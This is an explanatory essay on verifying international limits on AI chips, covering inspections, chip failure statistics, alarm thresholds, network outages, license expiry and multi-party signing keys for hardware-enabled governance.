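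The IAEA's cameras take still pictures rather than video, which saves battery power. Software picks out the pictures with movement, and inspectors compare them with the plant's reported operations, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2016). Cameras in a server hall could likewise show whether anybody had opened a rack on a day when the operator reported no maintenance.

The equipment also fails for ordinary reasons. The IAEA guide describes a toolbox that blocked a camera's view and was big enough to hold the nuclear material in that area, so inspectors had to re-establish the inventory. The operator switched to smaller toolboxes. At another plant, an inspection team lost almost two days of saved measurements, most probably to a computer virus, and had to choose new samples and start over. A verifier that keeps its only record on one device inside the site risks the same loss.

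A data center would be harder to seal than a plutonium store because people have to open its racks. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald reported for an American supercomputing center, a site with 5,000 chips would replace one about every 16 days. Each time, someone would have to break a seal, and an inspector or a camera would have to confirm the swap.

A more serious difference is that the IAEA doesn't inspect the weapons programs of the nuclear powers, and those powers choose which of their civilian plants to offer for inspection. The agency's experience is therefore good evidence that seals, cameras and local storage work at declared civilian sites, but weak evidence about whether the United States or China would let foreign equipment into an intelligence agency's data center.

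### Inspectors who stay

If the technology isn't trustworthy enough, human inspectors can replace some of it. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Inspectors at a chip site could count the chips, watch repairs and guard the recorder.

Counting 5,000 chips at ten seconds each takes almost 14 hours, which is too long to do every day. Checking a random sample of 300 slots takes 50 minutes and has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty slot if 50 chips are missing. If only one chip is missing, the chance is 6 percent.

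Inspectors may also be unable to report a problem quickly. A secret site is very unlikely to let foreign inspectors keep their phones, so they might have to leave the building or ask their hosts for an outside line before they could report what they found.

A rival state's intelligence agency would find resident inspectors very hard to accept, because they would see the layout, the staff and the working hours. A compromise is to keep them at the gate. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles leaving certain former missile factories, but couldn't enter the factories themselves. They only had to stop vehicles big enough to carry a missile. An AI chip fits in a backpack, so inspectors at a data center would have to search every bag as well.

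### Chips that stay switched off

The last option is to stop using the chips. The operator turns off the power, inspectors confirm that it is off and seal the racks or circuit breakers, and the verifier checks regularly that nothing has changed. Chips without power can't answer a nonce, so the verifier relies on seals, cameras and physical counts of the chips to know that they are still there.

Switching a whole site back on is fairly easy to detect, because 5,000 H100s at 700 watts each draw 3.5 megawatts before cooling. A single server with eight chips would be much harder to spot on the electricity meter of a large military base, so the racks need their own seals. The chips also remain a breakout risk, because a state that decides to leave the agreement can cut the seals and turn the chips back on.

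Barnett describes this as a last resort for chips whose monitoring other states don't trust. Its main drawback is that the owner can no longer use the chips for anything, including permitted work such as running existing AI models.

### What recent treaty proposals require

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, would set up a technical body to verify compliance. If that body judged that its current methods couldn't give enough assurance about certain AI hardware, the owner would have to power the hardware off as a last resort, and inspectors or another approved method would have to continually verify that it stayed off.

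The treaty would apply to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The draft acknowledges that military and intelligence data centers may exceed this low limit even if their work has nothing to do with AI. Such sites would get lighter checks, with more automation and less physical access for foreign inspectors, though the draft warns that other parties may see this as unfair. If the lighter checks can't show that nobody is using the chips for forbidden work, the power-off rule applies.

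That condition matters because even one exempt site could defeat the limit on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to do 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the total above which their treaty bans a training run. At the same efficiency, 5,000 would take about 2.3 days. A site with that many chips could complete a banned run between a courier's weekly visits, and the courier would still find every chip in place. Hand-carried check-ins are therefore much better suited to export controls than to training limits, because an export regulator mainly wants to know whether the chips are still there.

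Lighter checks would be more credible if hardware could reliably report its own use. Scher and colleagues think mechanisms that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret would take two to five years to develop. They expect that, until then, verification would probably require either constant on-site monitoring or switching the chips off.

Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, is less confident that states would cooperate. He warns that they may refuse to include chips in sensitive military data centers and may stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect. Even if a state honestly declared all its chips, its rivals would still want proof that its closed sites held no undeclared ones.

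States could reduce the number of difficult sites by moving AI chips out of them. The draft treaty asks parties to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers. If an intelligence agency put its AI chips in a separate building, inspectors could check that building without going near the agency's other systems. They would still be close to some of the agency's secrets, but the agency could decide in advance which ones.

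The power-off rule has a large loophole for the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. They would be the only initial members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions, so either could apparently block an order to switch off its own secret site. The other would then have to tolerate the site or threaten to leave the agreement.

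## Telling ordinary outages from removed chips

At a site with a working connection, most chips check in every day. Nearly all of those that don't will have an ordinary fault, but a few may have been removed from the site. To set a sensible alarm threshold, the verifier needs to know how often chips fail, how long they usually go without checking in and how many never resume.

### How often large fleets fail

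Companies that train large models keep detailed records of failures, because one faulty chip can stop a job that runs on thousands. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about eight times a day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 678 stops in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The two jobs differ in size and length, so only the mix of causes is comparable.

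| Cause of the stop | Llama 3 | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU processor | 148 | 50 |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 155 |
| Devices on the server's internal data bus | not listed | 122 |
| Software bugs | 54 | 48 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 36 |
| Server maintenance | 32 | 42 |
| Other | 78 | 225 |

Faulty processors were the top cause of failures at Meta until the company fixed specific faults and isolated malfunctioning GPUs. Memory then became the top cause. A failure rate from one fleet may therefore not hold for the next, even at the same company.

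Estimates for a fleet of 100,000 GPUs also vary. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the software company Lablup's study of a cluster with 504 Nvidia B200 chips, cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 stops per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have about 29 stops a day if each server held eight GPUs.

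Most of these stops wouldn't keep a chip from checking in for long. A memory error can end a training job, but the chip usually works again after a restart and can then answer a nonce. Of the 17 failures that Lablup recorded in 55 days, only four clearly cut a chip off: two GPUs dropped out of their servers, and two machines became unreachable. The others included slow machines and errors on the links between chips. Software also accounts for many faults. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that 46 percent of maintenance tickets at a ByteDance cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs concerned software, 41 percent hardware, and 13 percent the building or its environment.

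Some faults look very much like a removal. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines seven cases at a German computing center in which a GPU "fell off the bus", meaning its server lost contact with it. In the five cases with complete records, readings such as temperature and power gave little or no warning before some or all of the chip's data disappeared.

The other chips in the server can help distinguish a removed chip from a faulty one. Staff normally switch a server off before they take out a chip, so in an eight-chip server, all eight go silent together and seven come back. When a fault cuts a chip's connection to the server (it "falls off the bus"), the others may keep reporting throughout. But a thief can wait for a real fault and take a working chip during the repair.

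### From failures to dead chips

The verifier can ignore outages of an hour or less, but not permanent ones. The number of chips that fail permanently depends heavily on what one counts as a failure.

In the Llama 3 job, faulty processors and GPU memory together caused 220 stops in 54 days. If each stop had meant a dead chip, the yearly loss would have been

220 × (365 ÷ 54) ÷ 16,384 ≈ 9 percent.

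A fleet of 100,000 chips would then lose 9,000 a year to failures, or about 25 a day. Somebody who removed 10,000 chips over the same year would add about 27 a day to that total. The verifier would see about 52 chips a day permanently stop checking in, and the operator could claim that all of them had failed.

Actual replacements are probably much rarer. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that an American supercomputing center replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, which gives the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 loses only about one chip a day, and 27 extra would be very hard to explain.

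Six replacements are too few for a precise rate, though, and the center's chips were busy only 41 to 51 percent of the time on average. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported much higher hardware failure rates in its AI clusters, at 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

If the verifier knew that 25 chips normally went dark each day, it would notice a rise to 52 within days, because chance alone would usually move the daily count by only about five. Even three extra a day would stand out after about a month if the normal rate held steady. But *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 A100s whose failure rate varied sevenfold. *AIReSim* (2026) describes the "bathtub curve", in which systematic hardware faults are most common when equipment is new and again when it is old. An operator who started removing chips in the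 first month could blame a bad batch, and the verifier would have no earlier record to check this against.

### Accounting for every dead chip

The verifier can avoid arguing about failure rates by asking for the dead chips. Suppose the operator reports 19,000 failures in a year but has sold 10,000 of those chips. It can hand over at most 9,000, which leaves it at least 10,000 short whether the normal failure rate is 9 percent or 0.45 percent.

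A return rule could work like this:

1. The operator reports a failed chip within a few days. If the chip still starts, it signs a last check-in.
2. The operator sends the chip to the manufacturer or to a store that the verifier controls.
3. An examiner checks the serial number, looks for signs of tampering and, where possible, asks the chip to sign a nonce.
4. The verifier retires the chip's key and records its replacement.

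A chip that can't start can't prove its identity with a signature. All four A100s that Cui and colleagues describe as replaced had failed to boot. The two replaced H100s had memory faults, so their processors might still have been able to sign. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a cheat could strip the identifier from one chip and fix it to another. An operator could, for example, buy broken H100s abroad, relabel them and hand them in in place of working ones. The manufacturer may be able to read an identifier inside a damaged chip or recognize the chip from production records, so a label alone shouldn't be enough. The examiner should also keep or destroy each chip, because an operator who got it back could submit it again.

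The deadline for delivering a dead chip also matters. If operators have 30 days, someone who removes 27 chips a day can have about 820 missing before the first deadline passes, compared with about 190 if they have seven days. But a short deadline is harder to meet for an operator who depends on a vendor's engineers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS keep a reserve stock to replace chips called in for random checks. The same stock could also replace failed chips, so an honest operator wouldn't lose computing power while an examiner did the paperwork.

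Some secure sites will refuse to let used hardware leave, but they could destroy it on the spot instead. An inspector would check the chip's identity, watch someone crush the silicon and take away enough fragments to prevent a second claim of destruction. Video would be cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that software can generate a false live feed. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors conducting any kind of video inspection give unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code.

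Operators may find it easier to hide the removal of spare chips than to pass off removed chips as dead. Cui and colleagues calculate that operators would need about 5 percent extra capacity to keep large jobs available 99.9 percent of the time. Lablup's cluster was similar, with three spare servers out of 63. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, 5 percent is 5,000 chips that may sit idle for months. If the rules exempt spares from check-ins, an operator could sell them all without missing a required check-in. The operator should either plug spares in for regular check-ins or store them under a seal that inspectors can check.

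### Fast alarms and accurate alarms

Physical accounting is slow, so the verifier still needs a rule for the first hours and days of silence. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem for decades, which is how to detect crashes among machines that work together. A program called a failure detector usually does this by monitoring heartbeats, the regular signals each machine sends while it is running, and marking a machine as suspect if it has been silent for too long.

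Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg's *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) describes failure detectors by two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually flags every crashed machine as suspect. Accuracy limits how often it flags working ones. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a detector can be complete by flagging every machine or accurate by flagging none.

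If there is no upper limit on how long a message can take, no detector can guarantee that it will catch every crash and never flag a working machine. Until a message arrives, a crashed machine and a very slow one look the same from outside. A shorter timeout catches crashes sooner but wrongly flags more slow machines, and a longer timeout does the reverse. Chandra and Toueg showed that machines can still coordinate if the detector makes mistakes for a while and eventually stops. One way to make the mistakes stop is to lengthen the timeout each time a flagged machine turns out to be alive.

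A chip verifier that copies that rule should cap the wait before an alarm. Otherwise, an operator could answer late on purpose, and each late answer would lengthen the next wait.

The phi accrual detector, which Naohiro Hayashibara and colleagues proposed in 2004, replaces the yes-or-no answer with a level of suspicion:

φ = −log<sub>10</sub>(*P*)

*P* is the probability, estimated from past arrival times, that the next message would take longer to arrive than the verifier has already waited. When *P* is 10 percent, φ is 1. At 1 percent it is 2, and at 0.1 percent it is 3. A verifier could send an automatic query when φ reaches a low threshold and call the operator when it reaches a higher one. With 100,000 chips checking in once a day, a threshold of 3 would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and a threshold of 6 about one every ten days.

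Those numbers are reliable only if past response times are a good guide to future ones. A chip that has answered within seconds for a year will have a very high φ after an hour's silence, even if the cause is a technician replacing a fan, because its past response times don't show how long repairs take.

Failure-detector theory deals mainly with machines that stop by accident, so even a perfect detector couldn't distinguish a chip under repair from a stolen one. Ahmadi and colleagues found that some protocols for small devices treat any late reply as a sign of compromise. PADS lists unresponsive devices separately, which suits AI chips better because altered firmware and a missing reply call for different responses.

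Measured repair times give a better idea of where to set the threshold. Cui and colleagues found that servers were available about 99.3 to 99.4 percent of the time, or down for nine or ten minutes a day. At that rate, 600 to 700 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would be down at any moment. A verifier who sent each chip one nonce a day, without retrying, would therefore get several hundred misses a day.

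Most of those chips would answer if the verifier tried again later. Cui and colleagues describe one H100 server that was down for two minutes. Other incidents, in which staff had to take a server out of service before restarting it, lasted 19 and 23 hours. Replacing hardware takes longer. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* assumes that recovery takes three hours after a software failure and three to five days after a hardware failure, but notes that hardware recovery may take longer for chips in high demand.

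Operators can also shorten outages. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that automated workflows at one cluster of new accelerators cut the average time to return a faulty server to service from 55.5 hours to about five hours within six months. If most restarts take less than a day, a verifier could keep sending nonces for 24 hours before counting a chip as silent. That would filter out most software faults, leaving mainly hardware repairs and removals.

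### Several missed check-ins in a row

Requiring several misses before an alarm looks like an easy way to avoid false ones. Suppose an honest chip has a 1 percent chance of missing its daily check-in, and each day is independent of the last. The chance that it misses three particular days in a row is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

With 100,000 chips, an alarm after a single missed check-in would go off 1,000 times a day. Requiring two misses would cut that to ten times a day, and requiring three would cut it to once every ten days.

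In practice, a chip that breaks on Monday is likely to be silent on Tuesday too. If one chip a day fails permanently, as the supercomputing center's replacement rate suggests, those failures alone produce about one three-day silence a day, which is ten times the calculated number. Repairs that last several days add more.

Missed check-ins also cluster on particular machines. In Lablup's study of 224 training sessions, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out. This is only a rough stand-in for missed check-ins, because operators left servers out for slowness and as a precaution as well as for breakdowns. At the German computing center, all seven cases of GPUs that fell off the bus came from three machines.

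If 5 percent of the chips cause half of all misses, and the fleet's average miss rate stays at 1 percent, those chips miss 10 percent of their check-ins. Even if each chip's misses are independent from day to day, an unreliable chip has a one in 1,000 chance of missing three in a row. In a fleet of 100,000, the 5,000 unreliable chips would cause about five false alarms a day. The verifier could judge each chip against its own record, but then the chips with the worst records would be the safest to steal. It would be better to require the operator to repair or retire chips that miss too often.

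Shared causes produce the largest errors in the calculation. When a power cut shuts down a site with 10,000 chips for three days, all 10,000 miss three check-ins for the same reason. Multiplying their separate probabilities would give a number so small that an ordinary blackout would look like coordinated removal. Smaller groups of chips can also fail together. Citing Alibaba's production data, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.051 percent of the switches that connect servers in a rack have a critical error or crash each month. A fleet with 2,000 such switches would have about one failure a month, and every chip that relied on that switch alone would go silent. Alibaba avoids this by connecting each server to two switches.

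The verifier should group silent chips by cause. If 50 chips behind the same network switch go silent in the same minute, it can open one inquiry instead of 50. To do so, it needs to know which chips share a switch, a power supply or a building, and a rival state may be reluctant to reveal that layout.

Grouping can also help hide a theft. An operator could remove 50 of the 10,000 chips during the blackout and then reconnect the other 9,950. Once power returns, the verifier should wait only as long as a normal restart takes, then treat each chip that still hasn't checked in as a separate case.

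Like a longer grace period, waiting for more misses gives a thief more time to tamper with a chip. If tampering takes 48 hours and the verifier waits for three misses, check-ins must be less than 16 hours apart. Daily check-ins would let the thief finish a full day before the third miss. More frequent check-ins prevent this, but they make the misses even less independent, because one overnight repair can then cause all three.

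### When a whole site goes dark

Under a treaty, the most alarming event would be all the chips in a data center stopping their check-ins at once. The operator might have started a breakout, or a cable or power supply might have failed. The verifier's level of concern should depend on how often each of these happens.

The following rates are invented for illustration. Suppose a breakout happens once per 100 site-years, meaning once a year across 100 sites. Innocent outages that last at least a day happen every two years at each site, and those that last at least a week happen once a century. Suppose also that every breakout silences the site for at least a week. The probability that a silence of a given length is a breakout is then

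breakouts ÷ (breakouts + innocent outages at least that long).

For 100 sites over one year, a day of silence gives 1 ÷ (1 + 50), or about 2 percent. A week gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50 percent. The table's values for the days between are based on the assumption that innocent outages become rarer with the square of their length, which fits both chosen rates.

| Silence has lasted | Innocent outages at least this long | Breakouts | Probability of a breakout |
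|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 days | 12.5 | 1 | 7% |
| 3 days | 5.6 | 1 | 15% |
| 7 days | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The verifier can't wait for the probability of a breakout to rise. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a site with 5,000 H100s could finish a banned training run in about 2.3 days, when that probability would still be only about 10 percent in this example. An alarm threshold of 50 percent would be far too high for such a site. But if the verifier responded after one day, about 50 of its 51 responses a year would be to innocent outages, so the first response would have to be routine and take little effort.

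The result depends heavily on the guess about how often breakouts happen. If they happen once per 1,000 site-years instead, the probability falls to 0.2 percent after a day and 9 percent after a week. Nobody has data for this rate, because no agreement of this kind has ever been in force. Two governments that distrust each other to different degrees could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same silent site.

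Innocent outages are easier to measure and reduce. A second cable on a different route or a better backup generator might cut day-long outages from one every two years to one every 20. If the breakout rate stayed the same, the probability that a day of silence meant a breakout would rise from about 2 percent to about 17 percent. An agreement could require such backups at every large site, which would make silence stronger evidence of a breakout without any change to the chips, as long as operators didn't cause outages on purpose.

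### Gaps in ship tracking

Analysts who track ships have more experience with this problem. Large ships carry transponders that broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which was designed to prevent collisions. Satellites and coastal stations pick up the signals. A crew can switch off the transponder to hide illegal fishing, but signals also disappear when reception is poor or too many ships transmit at once.

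In *Hot Spots of Unseen Fishing Vessels* (2022), Heather Welch and colleagues tried to separate deliberate gaps in ships' transmissions from other gaps. They looked for gaps of half a day or more that began far from shore, in waters where satellites normally received signals well. If a ship had been transmitting regularly there before it disappeared, poor reception was an unlikely explanation. They estimated that deliberate gaps hid up to 6 percent of fishing vessels' activity. Many of these gaps were near the edges of national fishing zones or in areas where ships transfer catches at sea.

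A chip verifier could put its own small device on each site's outside connection and record how often the device responded. If the device kept responding after the chips stopped, the fault would probably be inside the site. If both stopped responding, the connection might have failed. The operator could also cause this by cutting the cable, but it could not blame a bad connection while the verifier's device was still responding.

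The ship data also show that a deliberate gap can have a lawful motive. Welch and colleagues linked gaps to attempts to hide from pirates and competing fishing crews. A data center might disconnect its chips to contain a computer virus or protect an unreleased product. A verifier who proved that the operator had disconnected the chips deliberately would still have to find out why.

Later work used satellite radar, which shows large vessels whether or not their crews are transmitting AIS signals. In *Satellite Mapping Reveals Extensive Industrial Activity at Sea* (2024), Fernando Paolo and colleagues compared radar images with AIS signals and found that about three-quarters of the industrial fishing vessels they detected didn't appear in public tracking data. Many of those vessels had never appeared in the data, so analysts had no gap to find. Chips that were never enrolled pose the same problem,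 because they have no check-ins to miss.

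## Handling denial-of-service attacks and network partitions

Some outages are deliberate. A saboteur can cut a cable, an attacker can flood a server with junk traffic, and an authorizer can stop answering license requests. The verifier has to work out who benefits from the outage, and the designer has to decide beforehand whether the chips should keep working during it.

### Who causes the silence and who pays for it

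| Cause | If the chips fail open | If the chips fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| An operator fakes a fault to hide a removal | The removed chips keep working elsewhere. The verifier bears the loss if it believes the story. | The removed chips stop when their licenses run out, and so do the chips left behind. Honest operators with real faults lose work too. |
| An outsider cuts a site's connection | Work continues. Both governments pay if one mistakes the sabotage for a breakout. | Work stops when the licenses run out. The site's owner and customers pay. |
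| An attacker disables the verifier's servers, which also issue licenses | Every site keeps working unobserved. The verifier may lose track of chips anywhere. | Every site stops within one license period. All operators pay. |
| The authorizer withholds licenses | Nothing happens, because the chips don't need licenses. | The chips stop. The operator pays, even if it has broken no rule. |

An operator could fake a fault by unplugging its router, removing 200 of its 5,000 chips and telling the verifier that a digger has hit the cable. If the verifier relies on heartbeats alone, it can't distinguish the missing 200 from the 4,800 still in their racks until the connection returns. Licenses discourage long fake outages, because the 4,800 would also stop working when their licenses expired. But an operator whose chips have several days left on their licenses can fake a shorter outage without losing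 any work.

A third country that wants two treaty partners to quarrel might cut the connections to several of one partner's largest data centers on the same night. This would look to the other partner like the start of a breakout. Fail-closed chips give outsiders another reason to attack. A criminal gang unable to get into a data center might still shut it down by blocking its license renewals, and then demand a ransom.

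An attack on the verifier's servers is easier to recognize, because chips owned by unrelated companies in different countries rarely stop checking in at the same minute. The verifier can confirm the attack by trying to reach its servers from its own devices on other networks. But an operator who knows when the attack will start can remove chips while every other site has also stopped checking in.

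An authorizer that wants leverage can withhold licenses without attacking anything. A heartbeat system has no licenses to withhold, but a dishonest verifier could still claim that check-ins never arrived. Signed receipts would help, because an operator that sent a check-in and got no receipt could immediately send a copy through a third party, who could then act as a witness.

Location checks could also be used to shut chips down. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can check or restrict its work. If that processor had to confirm the chip's location before letting it run, whoever controlled the landmark servers used for the check could shut the chip down by ignoring its requests. The paper suggests making requests anonymous, so that a server's operator couldn't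 tell which chip to ignore, and having chips accept landmarks from several states.

### When an attack becomes a shutdown

A fail-closed chip shuts down if no new license arrives before the current one expires, whether the authorizer has refused to renew it, a cable has broken or someone is jamming the connection. Anyone who can block the messages for longer than the license has left can therefore switch the chip off, a power the designer meant only the authorizer to have. A fail-open chip keeps working during an attack, but the operator can use those hours or days to move chips unobserved.

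Software companies have already had this problem. In March 2010, an attack on the game publisher Ubisoft's servers locked some paying customers out of *Assassin's Creed II* for several hours, because the game wouldn't run without a connection to those servers. In August 2007, a fault in Microsoft's validation service lasted about 19 hours and marked thousands of legitimate copies of Windows as counterfeit, which disabled features on some Windows Vista computers.

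Microsoft's software was supposed to assume that customers' copies were valid when its servers were down, but in this incident the servers were running and giving wrong answers. An AI chip that keeps working when it gets no reply could be just as vulnerable if it shuts down when a server refuses its license by mistake.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues more broadly that a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure and would help hackers. It notes that Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. Most licensing proposals cover only data-center AI chips, so the scanners are a weak example. The argument about a single point of failure is stronger, because in a scheme with one server and one signing key, one successful attack could stop every chip that depends on them.

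Chips can also slow down instead of shutting off when a license expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU with an expired license drops to 1 percent of its performance. A site with 5,000 chips would then do the work of 50. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the training run that 5,000 H100s could finish in 2.3 days would take about 230 days. Customers would still lose nearly all of their service.

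Petrie and colleagues suggest a fallback that would protect customers better. Chips without a current license could go on running AI models that the authorities had already approved as safe, or do any work at all in a small, isolated cluster. A hospital could keep using an approved model during an outage, but a developer couldn't train a large new one. The main drawback is that the fallback has to work without anyone's permission. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that nobody could fix a security hole in it without the users' cooperation.

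### A broken cable, hour by hour

Suppose a site has 5,000 chips that check in every day at noon. Each check-in renews the chip's license for seven days, and the chip has a clock that the operator can't change. The grace period is 12 hours, and opening a chip to copy its key takes 48 hours. At 3 p.m. on a Wednesday, the site's only network cable breaks.

| Hours since the break | Time | What happens |
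|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wednesday, 3 p.m. | The connection fails. The chips keep working on licenses that last until noon the next Wednesday. |
| 21 | Thursday, noon | All 5,000 chips miss a check-in. The verifier opens one inquiry for the whole site. |
| 33 | Thursday, midnight | The grace period ends. The operator should have started using a reserve connection by now. |
| 45 | Friday, noon | It is 48 hours since the last valid answers, so the verifier can no longer rule out a copied key. |
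| 55 | Friday, 10 p.m. | If the operator started a banned training run when the cable broke, it could now be finished. |
| 141 | Tuesday, noon | The chips miss their sixth check-in and have one day left on their licenses. |
| 165 | Wednesday, noon | The licenses expire and all 5,000 chips stop. |

The seven-day license gives an honest operator almost a week to restore contact. If the operator fails, the chips shut down, which costs $240,000 a day at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. With a heartbeat alone, the chips would keep running at hour 165, and the verifier would only record a seventh missed check-in.

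The same license does little to enforce a limit on training. A week at full speed is long enough for about three training runs of the size that Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban. A two-day license would interrupt the first run before it finished, but it would also shut down a compliant site whose cable took three days to repair.

The site has this much time only because its chips renew every day. If they renewed only on Mondays at noon, their licenses would run out at hour 117, and a cable break at 11 a.m. on a Monday would stop the site an hour later. Daily renewal also helps during an attack on the authorizer's servers. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 chips has seven-day licenses and spreads its renewals evenly over the week. If each chip renews only when its license is about to expire, about 14,300 chips stop for every day the servers are down. If every chip renews daily, none stops for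 the first six days. But daily renewal also means that a stolen chip always has at least six days left on its license, compared with an average of three and a half.

If the site used Petrie's security blocks, a power failure on Saturday would remove the whole buffer by resetting every allowance to zero, and the chips would need new licenses while the cable was still broken. Storms and earthquakes often knock out power and communications together, so sites with these blocks would need good backup power as well as a reserve connection.

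### Getting licenses through

Cable repairs at sea can take much longer than a week. The volcanic eruption in Tonga in January 2022 broke the country's international cable, which was out of service for about five weeks. In February 2023, Taiwan's Matsu Islands lost both of their cables to the main island within a week and waited until the end of March for the repair. Taiwanese officials suspected two Chinese ships but couldn't prove that either crew had acted deliberately. Two governments in a dispute over chips that have stopped checking in could easily have the same trouble proving whether a cable was cut on purpose.

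A license would have to be valid for about 50 days to outlast the Matsu outage, but a stolen chip could then also keep running for up to 50 days. Shorter licenses need a backup way to deliver renewals during an outage, and Petrie suggests satellite links as well as couriers.

Even a modest satellite link would be fast enough. If each check-in takes 1 kilobyte, 5,000 chips send 5 megabytes, which takes four seconds at 10 megabits per second. Security blocks exchange much more data. With 10,000 blocks per chip, 16 bytes for each nonce and 64 for each signature, the total is

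5,000 × 10,000 × (16 + 64) bytes = 4 gigabytes,

or about 53 minutes at the same speed.

However, the verifier may be unable to check the chips' location over the satellite connection. Signals sent through a geostationary satellite take almost half a second for the round trip, a delay consistent with a chip anywhere on Earth. An operator who had moved its chips could fake a cable fault to use the satellite instead. The verifier could guard against this by issuing only short licenses over the satellite, perhaps for two days, and repeating the location check as soon as the cable worked again.

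Reserve routes also have to be independent. Two cables in the same trench protect against a faulty connector, but one digger can cut both. Cables run by separate companies along separate routes give better protection against outsiders, though a state that controls the telephone companies can cut both and jam the satellite signal. A courier or an inspector at the gate may then be the only route left.

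If a site's security officers mainly worry about leaks, they could accept licenses over a link that carries data only inward, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests. This works for licenses that name a particular chip. The authorizer could even broadcast them by satellite, because they are useless on any other chip. Security blocks that use random nonces would still need a way to send them out.

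The authorizer can protect its side of the connection by running several servers in different places and on different networks. The servers should share a record of the licenses they issue, because otherwise an operator could get a license from each one and save up the extra running time.

Chips at a disconnected site can also keep records until the connection returns. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls for enough protected memory in each device to hold months of logs. If every chip sent a nonce to ten others each hour and saved the signed answers at 200 bytes each, it would record 48 kilobytes a day, or 2.4 megabytes over a 50-day outage. Once reconnected, the verifier could search the logs for chips that had stopped answering.

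If the operator had removed 200 chips, the other 4,800 would have recorded their absence. The operator would have to open many chips to falsify those records. If it had moved all 5,000 chips together and rebuilt their network, the logs would show only a short interruption, much like a power failure. The logs would also arrive too late to stop anything, so they can help settle a dispute after an outage but can't replace check-ins during one.

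### Several signatures and spare keys

The keys that sign licenses are an even more attractive target than the network. Anyone who steals a copy can issue unlimited licenses, and an attacker who destroys every copy can stop the chips from ever getting another license.

To guard against the destruction of keys, Petrie proposes encrypted backups in several places, tamper-resistant hardware to store and use the keys, and strict physical security. But each backup is another copy that someone could steal. To limit the damage from theft, he recommends different keys for different batches of chips. If a fleet of 100,000 chips were divided into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 5,000 chips. These precautions are especially important in his design because nobody can replace a chip's public key after the chip leaves the factory.

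He also recommends that several parties sign each license together. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, any *k* of the *n* signers can issue a valid license, so a thief needs *k* keys to forge one. Renewals stop once *n* − *k* + 1 signers refuse, lose their keys or go offline, leaving fewer than *k* available. The last column of the table assumes five signers, each independently offline 1 percent of the time.

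| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Signers whose absence stops renewals | Renewal attempts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | About 1 in 20 |

Requiring three of five signers is a reasonable compromise for protecting against both hackers and accidents. The failure rates underestimate the risk if the signers share a weakness, such as the same software, because one attack could then disable them all.

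The rules also have to cover a signer that doesn't answer, so designers face the same choice between failing open and failing closed with governments that they face with chips. Ansari lists this timeout problem among the open questions about joint control of training runs, for which no prototype exists. If silence counts as consent, an attacker who wants a license can jam the signer most likely to refuse. If it counts as refusal, an attacker who wants to stop the chips can jam enough signers to block the license.

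### The power to refuse

A government can also make chips lock on purpose by refusing to sign an update. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyze a system in which chips enforce rules approved by several major states. Each version of the rules expires after a period such as three months, and all of these states must sign the next one. If no new version arrives in time, the chips lock.

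Requiring every approver to sign protects each one from rules that the others might write against it. But it also lets any approver demand concessions by refusing to sign as the deadline approaches. The most dangerous case is an approver that has secretly broken the lock on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and shut down everybody else's data centers while its own kept running.

Aarne and Petrie propose making it easier to extend the current rules than to change them. A change would still need every approver's signature, but a majority, or even a single approver, could extend the existing version. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centers. Chips could attest which version they are running, but the state might claim that the missing chips had been lost in transit. If extensions need a majority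 and there are three blocs, any two can put pressure on the third.

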